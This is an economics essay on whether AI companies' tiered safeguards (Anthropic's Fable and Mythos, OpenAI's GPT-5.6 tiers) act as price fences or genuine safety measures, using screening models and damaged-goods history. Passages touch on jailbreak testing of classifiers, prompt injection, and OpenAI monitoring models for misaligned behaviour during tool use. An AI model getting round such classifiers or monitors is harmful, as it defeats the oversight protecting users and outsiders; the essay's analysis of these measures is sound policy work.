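Some of the customers who pay most for AI see safeguards mainly as an obstacle. A company that tests its clients' networks by breaking into them needs a model that will write a working attack, and a laboratory that designs gene therapies needs one that will discuss viruses in detail. A classifier that stops such work halfway makes the product worse for these buyers, who might pay a good deal to remove it. Sellers would then have a reason to put the heaviest restrictions on the cheap tiers.

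### When the best customers dislike safeguards

The law firms in the earlier example valued safeguards more than students did. Suppose the high types are security companies instead, which value capability just as much but value safeguards at only 1 per unit, because blocked work cancels part of the benefit. Students still value a unit at 2. With equal numbers of each, the formula for the cheap tier's safeguards gives

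s_L = 2 − (1 − 2) = 3

Students get more than their efficient safeguard level of 2, which is more protection than they would choose if they had to pay its full cost. Security companies get their efficient level, 1. In the table, capability stays at 4 for students and 8 for security companies, and only the safeguards on the student version vary.

| Safeguards on student version | Its price | Price of top version | Profit per student | Profit per security company | Average profit |
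|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (efficient) | 28 | 59 | 18 | 26.5 | 22.25 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 61 | 16 | 28.5 | 22.25 |

The third unit costs 2.5 to supply, and students pay only 2 for it. The seller adds it anyway because it makes the student version less attractive to security companies, which raises the price they will pay for the top version by 1.

In a more extreme case, no buyer values the safeguard. Let σ_L be 0 and σ_H be −1, so that students are indifferent to it and security companies would pay 1 per unit to avoid it. If only buyers and the seller count, the efficient amount is zero on both tiers. The formula still puts one unit on the student version, solely to discourage security companies from buying that version. This unit costs the seller 0.5 per student, but the student price stays at 24 and the top price rises from 56 to 57, so average profit rises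 from 20 to 20.25.

If the restriction costs nothing to add, the seller can go much further by raising the student version's capability from 4 to the efficient 6, adding twelve units of restriction, and charging students 36 and security companies 64. A security company would value the student version at 48 − 12 = 36, exactly its price, so it gains nothing by switching. Average profit is 25, as high as if the seller could tell the two groups apart. Restrictions, rather than reduced capability, now keep security companies from buying the student version. A cheap tier of this kind could be very capable and still not attract the customers who would pay most.

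*On the strategic use of risk and undesirable goods in multidimensional screening* (Lachapelle and Santambrogio, 2010) studies this problem with a continuous range of buyers and a feature that buyers dislike and that costs nothing to add. It shows that the seller can profit from the feature when buyers who value quality less also mind the feature less. If buyers' dislike of the feature is unrelated to how much they value quality, the seller never uses it. The seller also never adds it to every option on the menu, because a feature that every buyer faces can't separate them. So a safeguard that a company applies equally to all its customers can't be a way to separate them.

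Yang (2021), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, proved a more general version of the condition. A seller does not profit from a wasteful restriction if the buyers who value the product most tend to mind the restriction least. If they mind it more, the restriction can be profitable, depending on the details of their tastes. Yang's example is an insurer whose office is up several flights of stairs. The climb discourages unfit people, who are also the most eager for insurance, so the insurer can use it to sort customers. A long queue might not sort them, because people at high risk may be unemployed and have time to wait. For AI, the question is whether the customers who value capability most are also the most bothered by refusals. That is plausible for security companies and much less so for a bank that wants a polite chatbot.

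### Railway carriages, printers and chips

The French engineer Jules Dupuit described this practice in 1849, long before Mussa and Rosen, and Ekelund (2000) lists the theory of price discrimination among the discoveries economists credit to him. Some French railways ran third-class carriages with wooden benches and no roof. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian 1997) quotes Dupuit's explanation that a roof and padded seats would have cost only a few thousand francs, but the companies left them off so that passengers who could afford second class would not travel third. First-class passengers, by contrast, got luxuries: "Having refused the poor what is necessary, they give the rich what is superfluous." Dupuit did not condemn the practice. He thought that charging some customers far more than others funded things that nobody would otherwise have produced.

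*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) gave the practice its modern name and collected cases from industry. IBM's LaserPrinter E was the ordinary LaserPrinter with a chip that made it pause, so it printed five pages a minute instead of ten. Intel did something similar with its 486 processor, selling three parts made from essentially the same piece of silicon (Tredennick, 1991). The full 486DX cost $588. The 486SX cost $258 and had its floating-point unit (the circuit for fast arithmetic on fractional numbers) switched off. SX owners who later wanted that unit could pay $799 for the 487SX upgrade, which was a full-function 486.

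OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* gives reasons to doubt the popular story that the SX was just a way to sell DX chips with a faulty floating-point unit. The DX had been shipping in volume since late 1989, and the SX appeared only in mid-1991, after manufacturing faults would have been most common. Engineering design software depended on the unit but word processors hardly used it, so Intel had found a feature whose absence most buyers of the cheaper chip wouldn't notice.

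Software is a closer parallel to AI because the seller can add a limit instead of removing a part. Varian's examples include Windows NT Workstation, which cost about $260 and accepted only ten simultaneous connections when used as a web server. The server edition cost $730 to $1,080 and accepted hundreds. One analysis Varian cites found that the two editions were essentially the same.

McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when such damage pays if both versions cost the same to supply. Let v be a buyer's value for the full version, λ(v) (lambda) the same buyer's value for the damaged one, and c the cost of either. Selling both is profitable if

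(λ(v) − c)/(v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full version alone. In words, the damage must hurt high-value buyers proportionally more, after allowing for cost. If every buyer values the damaged version at the same fraction of the full one, as in the Mussa-Rosen model, it never pays. A Mussa-Rosen seller degrades the cheap version only because lower quality also costs less to supply.

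Suppose a full model is worth 64 to a security company and 48 to a student. A restricted version is worth 50 to the security company but still 48 to the student, who never asks about the blocked topics. Either version costs 36 to supply. McAfee's ratio is then 12/12 = 1 for students and 14/28 = 0.5 for security companies, so restricting the cheap version is profitable.

Without a restricted version, the seller earns the most by charging 64 and serving only security companies, for an average profit of 14. With one, it can charge students 48 and security companies 62, for an average profit of 19. The security companies pay 2 less than before because they could now buy the restricted version instead. If the seller lowers both prices by another 1, students gain too, and the average profit is 18, still more than the original 14. Every buyer is then better off because the seller offers a deliberately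 worse product. Deneckere and McAfee showed that this can happen, and it is the main reason economists don't treat damaged goods simply as an abuse.

The result changes if the model costs only 20 to supply. Without a restricted version, the seller would then sell the full version to everyone at 48. Introducing the restricted version lets it charge security companies 62, while students still pay 48 but now get a restricted model. Security companies lose 14 each and no buyer gains. As Varian argues, the outcome depends on whether the worse version brings in customers whom the seller would otherwise have shut out. With many kinds of buyer, the conditions for everyone to gain are much stricter.

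### One model under two names

Anthropic sells one model both with and without some of its safeguards. In April 2026 it released a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, because the model was so good at hacking. On June 9 it launched two successors that share the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which has safeguards lifted in some areas, was for the existing group.

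Fable's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic tested Fable on offensive hacking with this fallback switched off and no attempt to evade the safeguards, and the classifiers kept it from making any progress. But more than 95 percent of ordinary sessions triggered no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos.

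This is close to what McAfee calls the ideal form of damage, which leaves the product's value to low types intact and cuts its value to high types as far as possible. The comparison also holds for later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. A lawyer or a programmer loses almost nothing by using Fable, while a company that develops exploits loses most of what it wanted from the model. Someone who saw only the design of the two products could reasonably take Fable for a damaged good like Intel's 486SX.

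The prices don't fit this view, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Sellers damage a good so that they can charge more for the undamaged version. A railway that charged the same fare for first and third class would have had no reason to take the roof off its third-class carriages.

Mythos Preview had earlier cost more, at $25 and $125 (Quartz, 2026). But Anthropic sold no restricted twin of it at the time, so the higher price was not a premium for the absence of restrictions. When the twin arrived, the unrestricted version's price fell to match it. This partly resembles the case in which every buyer gains, since the public got a model it could not have bought before and the original partners paid less than half as much. But the public had been kept out for a different reason. In Deneckere and McAfee's theory, the seller prices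 low types out because serving them would mean a lower price for everyone. Anthropic said it didn't yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release.

The arrangement has continued. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September at the same base price, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Fable 5.2 followed in November at $8 and $40.

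### Vetting instead of a price

Buyers have to apply for access to Mythos, and Anthropic decides based on who they are and what their work is for. A first-class ticket, by contrast, is available to anyone who has the fare.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives qualifying security professionals what Anthropic calls "reduced blocking classifiers". People outside the programme can still use the ordinary models to check their own code for weaknesses or patch known faults, but the classifiers may interrupt them when they analyse malicious software or test whether an attack works. The programme covers Mythos as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are below Fable on the menu, and it reached these lower tiers first. When Anthropic announced an expansion in August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that vetted organisations already had reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, and that access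 to Mythos-class models through the programme would follow. A seller using restrictions to push customers up the menu would be unlikely to lift them on the cheaper models first.

OpenAI launched a similar scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can join by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's programme after enrolling in OpenAI's, and calls the two similar. Anthropic's programmes also accept vetted individuals, who are unlikely to be among its biggest customers.

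Still, money can affect who gets access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* reports that Anthropic upgraded its code-scanning product, Claude Security, to use Mythos 5 for customers on its Enterprise plan. Those customers get some of the restricted model's abilities through a commercial plan, but this is much narrower than direct access to the model. They can use it only inside a tool that looks for weaknesses and recommends fixes, and a qualified person has to approve any change to the code.

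Microsoft's policy fits better with the view that large customers get fewer restrictions. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, with filters for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. Customers can adjust these filters within limits, but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off. In 2025 Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed customers", those who work with a Microsoft account team, and only for certain uses. Suppliers generally assign account teams to customers who spend a lot, so this rule has some of the same effect as a price for fewer restrictions, though it isn't one. A small company with a good reason to loosen the filters, such as one that moderates violent content, might be unable even to apply.

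Checking identity doesn't prove a safety motive either. Sellers have long used identity checks to set prices, as with student and pensioner discounts. Anthropic has a team plan for scientists that is open only to verified heads of research groups at academic and non-profit institutions, and it offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project. But if Anthropic vetted security companies for profit, it would probably have used what it learned to charge them more. Instead, it charged them the same price for Mythos 5 as everyone else paid for Fable 5.

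### Telling a price fence from a safety measure

A price fence is a restriction meant to stop high-paying customers from buying the cheap version. Even in theory, it can look exactly like a safety measure. In the case where students don't care about a restriction and security companies would pay 1 per unit to avoid it, suppose each unit also prevents harm worth 1 to outsiders (e = 1). A regulator who counted everyone's interests would put one unit on the student version, where the cost of adding slightly more restriction reaches 1. The regulator would put none on the version for security companies, because the loss to them would cancel the benefit to outsiders. The profit-seeking seller chose the same two levels without considering outsiders.

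A seller that restricts its cheap version for safety reasons could still charge more for the unrestricted one, because any restriction makes the cheap version less attractive to security companies. Vetting and closer monitoring also cost money. A premium is therefore weak evidence of a price fence unless it is well above those costs. The absence of a premium is stronger evidence against one, and Mythos 5's list price included no premium. However, large customers rarely pay exactly the list price, so discounts and minimum commitments in private contracts could still create one.

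Knowing whom the companies turn away would be better evidence. If the restriction is a safety measure, a rich company with no security work should fail to get Mythos at any price, and a poor researcher with a good record should succeed. If it is a price fence, the reverse should happen. Outsiders could test this by submitting applications to trusted-access programmes, varying the applicant's budget and credentials separately. McAfee ran a similar test of a rumour that FedEx holds back its cheaper parcels, sending next-day and second-day packages from Pasadena to four destinations. Tracking records showed that three of the four second-day packages sat in a Los Angeles depot for a day before travelling as fast as the next-day ones. Acceptance rates by size of customer, if companies published them, would be nearly as useful as such a test.

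A price fence only has to be inconvenient enough to deter most of the customers who would pay more. McAfee describes a Sharp DVD player whose cheaper version could play European discs, but came with a plastic cover that hid the necessary button on the remote control. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover, which Sharp could tolerate because a few clever customers cost it very little. Anthropic can't tolerate a jailbreak by someone planning a cyberattack, and it put far more effort into its safeguards. Before launch, outside testers in its bug bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours on Fable's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly any request, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. So much effort makes little sense if the aim is only to protect sales of Mythos, which cost the same anyway.

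How a company treats false alarms also gives some evidence of its motives. At launch, Anthropic admitted that its classifiers were stricter than would be ideal, and the one for biology and chemistry caught most requests in those fields. A seller using restrictions as a price fence would want to keep the false alarms, at least for scientists who would pay to escape them. Two months after launch, Anthropic changed the safeguards for ordinary Fable users, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in testing. This made Fable more useful to some of the people who might otherwise have sought special access. Competition could have forced the same change, since a frustrated biologist can switch to OpenAI, but the change still counts against the idea that Anthropic was using false alarms to sell something better.

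The evidence on monitoring is the least favourable to the companies. Lifting a classifier for a vetted customer is easier to defend if the company can still see what the customer does. Anthropic stores all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, and members of the Cyber Verification Program must also accept data retention. However, organisations that already have an exemption from retention on Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work with no stored data. Anthropic is developing a system to run automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with neither data retention nor automated monitoring. There are good reasons for such exemptions, since a hospital or a bank may be legally unable to let a supplier keep its data. But large organisations are the most likely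 to ask for an exemption and to have the bargaining power to get it. If Anthropic grants exemptions to big accounts and refuses them to small ones with equally good security, the big accounts are getting weaker monitoring because of what they spend.

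## The view that safeguards follow a model's capability, not its price

AI companies explain the differences between tiers more simply, saying they match safeguards to what a model could help someone do. On this view, a model that can break into a bank's network needs stronger safeguards than one that struggles to find a bug, whatever their prices. Because the most capable models are usually the most expensive, cheap tiers would often have weaker safeguards even if no seller tried to steer customers toward more expensive ones.

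In the worked examples, this view means that e, the benefit to outsiders per unit of safeguards, rises with capability q. Suppose e is half of q. A unit of safeguards then spares outsiders harm worth 2 on the student version, where q is 4, and harm worth 4 on the top version, where q is 8. Someone who counted everyone's interests would put more safeguards on the top version, so the gap would not be a distortion. Screening can still affect safeguards indirectly. The seller cut the student version's capability from the efficient 6 to 4 to deter law firms from buying it, which also reduced the safeguards it needs. This doesn't hurt outsiders, because the weaker model is also less dangerous.

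### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, and Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous one.

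OpenAI tests each model against indicative thresholds. One is a score of 31 percent on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, which is about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the evidence and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient for release.

These safeguards can begin before a model has a price. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It encrypted the model's stored versions, monitored all internal work in which Astra used tools, and paused any work that did not comply. Astra didn't go on sale until September 3, and a theory of price menus can't explain safeguards on a product that isn't yet for sale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whenever the public version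 uses tools, OpenAI also monitors it for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own account. This monitoring takes significant computing power.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which in 2025 sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic met the deployment standard for level 3 with classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards, with exemptions for some users. Its more recent assessments often compare a model with others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, relies partly on the finding that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. OpenAI similarly skipped tests for Critical biological capability on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High capability. Cheap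 models may therefore get less testing simply because the company has already tested a stronger model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without mitigations might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google runs early-warning tests to check whether a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model has reached one, Google reviews a written safety case before launching it publicly. None of the three companies makes price a trigger for safeguards.

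All three frameworks concern severe harm, which limits what the capability view can explain. A cheap chatbot can give a suicidal teenager terrible advice as easily as an expensive one can. OpenAI applies its usage policies to all its services and adds protections for users it believes are under 18. If a company weakened such protections on a cheap tier, it could hardly justify the decision by citing the model's limited hacking ability.

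### Why capability and price rise together

Larger models generally take more computing power to run, and buyers will pay more for better answers, so price is a fair guide to capability at any given moment. For instance, in an OpenAI test of building exploits for recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of three models, succeeded 31.5 percent of the time. Sol, the next most expensive, succeeded at most 5.5 percent of the time, and Luna, the cheapest, never succeeded.

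Price and capability are much less closely linked over time, so we can tell the two explanations apart. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Terra as competitive with the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. If safeguards depended on a model's price relative to the rest of the lineup, the cheapest tier would stay weakly protected however capable it became. If they depend on capability, cheap models should get stronger safeguards as they cross each capability threshold, even while they remain the cheapest on sale.

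Anthropic's Sonnet models got stronger safeguards as they became more capable, with no change in price. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, was at safety level 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, was at level 3. Both cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

### GPT-5.6: one rating, two sets of safeguards

OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity when it released them in July 2026, but it did not give them identical safeguards.

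| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in biology and cybersecurity | High | High | High |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text-based topic classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety reasoner, which blocks high-risk answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account monitoring and enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation-based topic classifier | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activation classifier that can pause an answer | No | Yes | Yes |

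Luna shares most of this list with the flagship, including the component that does the blocking. A seller who wanted weak protection to drive customers away from Luna would have had good reason to omit that component.

The difference still matters. On Sol and Terra, either kind of topic classifier can send a conversation to the safety reasoner, so one can catch what the other misses. On Luna, a dangerous conversation that the text-based classifier misses never reaches the safety reasoner, so the model's own refusal is the only real-time protection left.

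OpenAI attributes the differences to the models' different capabilities. The evidence supports this for cybersecurity. In tests of the versions OpenAI released in August, Luna fell below the High threshold for attacking web applications and Sol exceeded it. Luna also succeeded in 8 of 13 simulated network attacks, compared with 10 of 12 for Sol.

The explanation is much weaker for biology. Both August models passed the High threshold on three of four tests. Luna scored higher than Sol on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, with refusals counted as correct answers. The next generation's scores on the virology questions were also close, at 49.1 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 50.6 percent for GPT-6 Sol. Activation classifiers help detect both biological and cybersecurity risks, so Luna's weakness at hacking doesn't justify leaving them off altogether.

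Cost could explain the rest. Each model needs its own activation classifiers, and Luna brings in far less money per token to pay for them. Screening, the Mussa-Rosen motive, is a less convincing explanation because it requires some customers to choose Sol over Luna for its activation classifiers, which most customers would notice only when an answer stopped halfway. If high-paying customers dislike the interruptions, the theory of price fences predicts that OpenAI would put the classifiers on Luna and leave them off Sol, the reverse of what it did.

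The omission does show that a capability rating doesn't determine which safeguards a model gets. OpenAI requires each package of safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Beyond that minimum, the company can weigh cost, annoyance to customers and any other factor. Three models with the same rating can therefore have different safeguards without violating the framework, and outsiders can't tell which factor explains the difference.

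The next two releases make it look less likely that OpenAI was introducing a new technology on its best models first. The August update kept the same safeguards, and in September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 counterparts. This implies that OpenAI built new activation classifiers for Sol and again built none for Luna. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists two more updates about Luna in October, so the September arrangement may no longer be current.

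GPT-6 Luna's output price is more than 90 percent lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's was at launch, but OpenAI kept the same set of safeguards. This fits well with the view that safeguards follow capability, because the risk ratings hadn't changed either.

Even so, ChatGPT users who pay more get the model with the extra classifiers, whether or not OpenAI meant to sell extra protection. The August update gave Plus and Pro subscribers a new version of Sol, while users of the free and cheapest paid plans got a different default model, evidently Luna.

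OpenAI's response to false alarms also fits the capability view. Its cybersecurity safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. A ChatGPT user whose harmless request is blocked can easily retry it on a less capable model. Similarly, Anthropic reroutes requests flagged on Fable to Opus 4.8. A seller using restrictions as a price fence would direct the customer to a more expensive product, but both companies direct the request to a less capable model, whose answer would add less to what an attacker could already do.

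The companies' thresholds mostly measure what a model can do, not what it can do per dollar, and this is the weakest point in their account. OpenAI's threat model includes small groups with moderate skill and little money attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. Serious hacking with AI takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and in the simulated network attacks a model passed if it succeeded once in 16 attempts. Eighty Luna tokens cost as much as one Astra token, so an attacker can make many more attempts with Luna on the same budget. Astra is plainly more dangerous to a well-defended bank, but it is less obvious which model is more dangerous to ten thousand small businesses with old software.

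### Anthropic's models from Haiku to Fable

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest historical case of a cheaper model with a lower level of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places it in the company's small, fast class of models. Anthropic released it in October 2025 at safety level 2, while the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were at level 3. Haiku cost a third as much as Sonnet. Anthropic's reason for the lower level was that Haiku posed only limited risks of helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The difference also fits the pattern that Mussa and Rosen's theory suggests, but Sonnet's upgrade at an unchanged price makes Anthropic's reason more credible.

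The 2026 models had fewer levels of safeguards than of price. Sonnet 5, released in June, got cybersecurity safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, although the Opus models were more expensive and more capable. Anthropic explained the similarity by saying that Sonnet 5, like the two Opus models, was far less capable at hacking than Mythos 5.

Anthropic added cybersecurity and biology safeguards to Fable. Capability alone can't explain how Fable differs from Mythos, since the two share one underlying model. The difference also depends on who the customer is.

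This division seems to have continued. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, lower-cost complement to Opus 5.5, and both have cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic will relax for vetted professionals. Fable 5.2 has the strictest safeguards of the models on general sale. Anthropic's vetting programme doesn't cover Haiku 5.5. Anthropic may think Haiku is too weak at hacking to need those classifiers, or professionals who need fewer restrictions may not be interested in the cheapest model.

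### When profit alone would protect the cheap tier

Uniform safeguards don't prove that a company is following a capability framework. A seller interested only in profit might choose them as well.

The earlier example showed this for a safeguard that already exists and costs nothing to copy. With equal numbers of students and law firms, the seller gives students full protection because a student's adjusted value, which economists call the virtual value, is above zero. This value is what a student will pay for a unit minus the information rent that the unit creates, or 2 − 1 = 1. OpenAI's common monitor design is somewhat similar, although running the monitor costs something.

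The more interesting question is when a seller would provide part of a safeguard it could copy for free. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, the benefit has two components. Applied to safeguards, a buyer of type σ values level s at

g(s) + σs

where g(s) is a benefit that all buyers share and that grows more slowly as s rises. It might represent stopping the chatbot from insulting people, which every buyer wants. The second term might represent protection that matters mainly to a bank or a law firm. For each type, the seller keeps adding safeguards until the next unit would bring in nothing:

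g′(s) + σ − (1 − F(σ))/f(σ) = 0

or until it reaches the best level it has developed. Where the adjusted value (the last two terms together) is positive, only that limit stops it.

Suppose σ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, g(s) is the square root of s, and developing level s costs 2s² per buyer. The lowest type's adjusted value is −1, so the seller would give that buyer no more than 0.25. That is also the highest level worth developing, so everyone gets the same protection. If the number of buyers quadruples, the development cost per buyer falls to s²/2. The seller then develops a level of about 0.65 and gives it to 81 percent of buyers. The rest get less, and the lowest type still gets 0.25. The efficient level would be 1 for everybody. Market growth has therefore opened a gap in protection that doesn't depend on what either version costs to copy.

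Dall'Ara and Sartori also consider a seller that may offer only one version. More buyers then get the undamaged product, but the seller develops it to a lower quality. In this example's larger market, everyone gets about 0.63, so the top level barely falls while the bottom level more than doubles.

A seller would sometimes choose to offer a single version even if no rule required it. Sandmann (2023), in *When Are Single-Contract Menus Profit-Maximizing?*, shows that this happens when higher quality raises value, net of cost, by a smaller percentage for high-value buyers than for low-value buyers. Suppose a law firm would pay 10 for a model with basic protection and 12 for one with full protection, while a student would pay 4 and 6. Serving either version costs nothing. Selling the full version to everyone at 6 earns an average of 6 per customer. If the seller offers both versions, the student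 pays 4 for the basic one. The law firm could also buy the basic version at 4 and gain 6, so it will pay only 6 for the full one. If the groups are equal in size, the average falls to 5.

In this example, selling two versions is never more profitable than selling one, whatever the mix of students and law firms. But some mixes lead the seller to raise the price of the full version to 12 and drop the students. Offering a single level of protection may therefore leave some people without the product instead of protecting everyone well.

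Selling two versions becomes more profitable if protection matters proportionally more to law firms than to students. For example, law firms might value the basic version at 10 and the full one at 18, while students value them at 4 and 5. If three buyers in ten are law firms, selling both versions earns an average of 6.4 per buyer. Selling only the full version earns 5.4 if the seller serves only law firms and 5 if it serves everyone. Customers like a bank that can't use a chatbot without strong filters would also favor selling two versions. Sandmann expects single versions to be most common for goods with low unit costs, such as data and software, but low copying costs alone aren't enough to make a single version more profitable.

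OpenAI must pay to build an activation classifier for each model, so this safeguard falls between one that is free to copy and one that has a separate cost for every customer. Suppose there are a million students and a million law firms with the original values for safeguards, and a classifier already protects the top version. Building one for the student version costs 1.5 million. Students would pay 2 million more for it, but the seller would have to charge the law firms 1 million less to keep them from switching. The seller's revenue would rise by only 1 million, so it leaves the classifier out even though students value it at more than it costs. The seller would build the classifier if it cost half a million, and leaving it out would be efficient if it cost 2.5 million.

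## The view that safety protects outsiders and no price menu supplies enough of it

The earlier calculation for the student version's classifier included only the gains to the seller and its customers. But a classifier that stops a cyberattack also protects the attacker's intended victims. Suppose it spares potential victims harm worth 4 for each student account it covers. With a million students, that adds 4 million to the 2 million the students would pay, so the classifier is worth building at any cost up to 6 million. The classifier still raises the seller's revenue by only 1 million, so the seller won't spend more than that on it.

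Mussa and Rosen's model leaves out such externalities. A seller that ignores them will provide too little protection on every tier, including the flagship.

### Who each safeguard protects

Some safeguards mainly protect the user, such as training a model to respond carefully to someone who is thinking about suicide, or defending against prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take control of a user's AI assistant. Others mainly protect a business that builds a product on the model and could lose customers or face a fine if the product misbehaves. Safeguards against helping with weapons, cyberattacks and fraud mainly protect people who have no dealings with the AI company.

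Mussa and Rosen's reasoning fits the protection of users and businesses fairly well, because someone on the buyer's side gains from that protection and might pay for it. The fit is imperfect, since a person in crisis isn't comparing price plans and the parents of a teenage user may never see the menu, but σ still measures something real in these cases. For a safeguard against weapons, an honest customer's σ is close to zero, or negative if false alarms interrupt their work, and a criminal's is far below zero. A seller might restrict its cheap tier anyway to get security companies to buy a more expensive one, but any benefit to outsiders would be incidental.

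One safeguard can protect several groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, apparently linked to the group ShinyHunters, who stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Monitoring that caught them sooner would have helped the key's owner, who might pay for it, and the later victims, who had no way to pay for it. A seller that considered only its customers would leave out the benefit to those victims when deciding how much monitoring to provide.

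### Safety that buyers do pay for

Sellers can get safety wrong even when all the harm falls on buyers. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) studies a monopolist whose customers differ in how often they have accidents with its product. Suppose a unit of safety spares a light user harm worth 1 and a heavy user harm worth 3. With equal numbers of each, the unit is worth 2 on average. But a seller with a single version that everyone buys can charge no more than its most reluctant customer will pay, so only the value that customer places on safety affects the price.

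If heavy users get much more out of the product than light users, the most reluctant customer is a light user, and the seller acts as if a unit of safety were worth 1. The most reluctant customer is instead a heavy user if heavy users get little extra benefit to offset their extra accidents, and the seller then acts as if a unit were worth 3. Safety can therefore be too low or too high.

Hua and Spier also let the firm sell many versions. When heavy users gain enough extra benefit, the result matches Mussa and Rosen's, in which the highest type gets efficient safety and everyone else gets too little. The firm could promise to compensate customers for accidents, but it chooses not to because most of the money would go to heavy users, whom it wants to charge more. A company that runs AI agents all day probably resembles these heavy users, since it gains more than an occasional user and has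 more chances to suffer an accident.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies the businesses that deploy a model. In its example, rival travel agencies use a chatbot that might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, so each invests in extra safety training. Competition generally pushes this investment above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit.

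The AI company bears none of these costs directly and benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates. An improvement to the underlying model helps every agency, but the company captures only part of the gain, so it may invest too little. The agencies would be willing to pay jointly for a safer model, but they don't because they bargain separately. Tsoy also finds that the AI company invests more in safety if it charges a subscription fee instead of earning its margin on each token. These results apply only to everyday errors, since Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks.

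When the victim is a bystander, the customer's interest in safeguards depends heavily on whether the customer can pay for the damage. Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, show that customers who can pay for the harm they do to others should bear its cost. A bank held liable in this way would want safeguards for its own sake, so σ would include part of the outsiders' interest. A fraudster who disappears with the money has no such reason to want them.

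### Outsiders in the worked example

If each unit of safeguards on a customer's version brings outsiders a benefit of e, someone who counted everyone's interests would keep adding safeguards until the last unit cost as much as it was worth to the buyer and outsiders together, which gives

s = σ + e

In the original example, students value a unit at 2 and law firms at 3, with equal numbers of each. The table shows what happens if e is 4.

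| | Student version | Top version |
|---|---|---|
| Level the seller chooses | 1 | 3 |
| Efficient level, counting only buyer and seller | 2 | 3 |
| Efficient level, counting outsiders too | 6 | 7 |
| Total shortfall | 5 | 4 |
| Part due to screening | 1 | 0 |
| Part due to the externality | 4 | 4 |

The top version, which has no distortion in Mussa and Rosen's sense, gets less than half the protection it should have. Perfect competition would raise the student version's safeguards from 1 to 2, because students would pay for the extra unit, but both versions would still fall 4 units short.

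Screening explains only one of the five units missing from the student version, but leaving out that unit wastes more once outsiders are counted. When only students counted, the waste was 0.5, the unit's value of 2 minus its cost of 1.5. With outsiders included, the unit is worth 6 and the waste is 4.5. Students are still no worse off without it, but outsiders lose 4 for every student.

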